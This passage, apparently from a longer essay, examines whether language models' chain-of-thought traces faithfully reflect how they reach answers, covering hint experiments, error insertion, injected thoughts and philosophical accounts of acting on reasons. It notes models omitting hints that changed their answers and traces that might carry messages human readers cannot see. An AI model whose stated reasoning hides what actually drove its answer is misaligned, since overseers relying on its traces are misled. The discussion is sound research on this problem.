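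Even if the trace strongly affects the answer, that doesn't show that the model acted on its stated reasons, because it could have copied an option named near the end of the trace. But these results do show that leaving a hint out of the trace and ignoring the trace are different failures, and a model can have one without the other.

A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that many experiments test the wrong property. They check whether the answer depends only on the trace, rather than whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Either property can hold without the other, since a trace may accurately report reasoning that determined the answer directly, or may affect the answer through a message that human readers can't see.

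The post compares error insertion to an experiment with a machine that controls your voice. Someone asks you which language most people speak in Paris, and the machine makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then lets you choose the last word of your answer. If you say "French", you contradict what you just said, and the experimenter records that your reasoning is unfaithful. But you never believed the claim about Italian, so it would be odd to criticise you for not acting on it.

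That is a good objection to faulting models for resisting inserted mistakes. It applies less to the injected thoughts about Einstein, because the models mostly accepted them and continued with similar thoughts.

The post also points out that people leave many influences out of their explanations without anyone concluding that human explanations are worthless. This is reasonable for minor influences, but in the cases studied in the hint experiments, the hint changed the answer. If Nadia said she took the flat for its large windows, when she would have refused it without her friend's advice, her explanation would leave out something most listeners would want to know.

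### What would show that a model acted on a stated reason

The strongest case that a model acts on its stated reasons would combine several results. The model would usually fail to give the answer without a trace. If an experimenter changed a stated premise and let the model continue, its answer would change in the direction the new premise supports, but it would stay the same after edits that don't affect the support. This pattern would hold even when the trace contained no answer to copy and no other sufficient reason for the answer. When asked why it gave its answer, the model would give the reason stated in the trace.

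Kudo and colleagues came closest to showing the central part of this pattern when they traced values from one written line of arithmetic to the next. The injected thoughts don't show it because both versions included an explicit instruction to leave the item out, so the model's answer didn't have to depend on the accompanying reason.

Here is how different accounts would apply to three simple cases. In each, the question is whether the model's answer is based on the argument in its trace:

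| Account | The model settles on an answer, then writes a sound argument for it | The model copies a false last line and ignores the argument | The answer follows changes in the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | No | Yes, unless the causal chain is deviant |
| Dispositional | No | No | Yes |
| Doxastic | Yes, if the argument seems good to the model | Yes, if the argument seems good to the model | Only if the argument seems good to the model |
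| What the model would say | Yes, if it would cite the argument | Yes, if it would cite the argument | Only if it would cite the argument |
| Boghossian's condition | No | No | Only if the model takes the premises to support the answer |

Neither the doxastic account nor the one based on what the model would say requires the argument to have influenced the answer, so both can give surprising results in the first two columns. They are also the easiest accounts to satisfy with a well-written trace, which makes them poor guides to whether the trace produced the answer. Ye avoids this problem by combining a doxastic condition with a causal one.

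If the full pattern appeared, people who hold a causal or dispositional view would have good grounds to say the model answered for the reason it stated. Those who accept Boghossian's condition could still deny it, because the pattern doesn't show that the model took its premises to support anything. So could anyone who thinks that only a being with beliefs or conscious experience can have reasons of its own. Further tests on traces are unlikely to persuade them, since they could accept every result and still say the model only behaves as if it had reasons.
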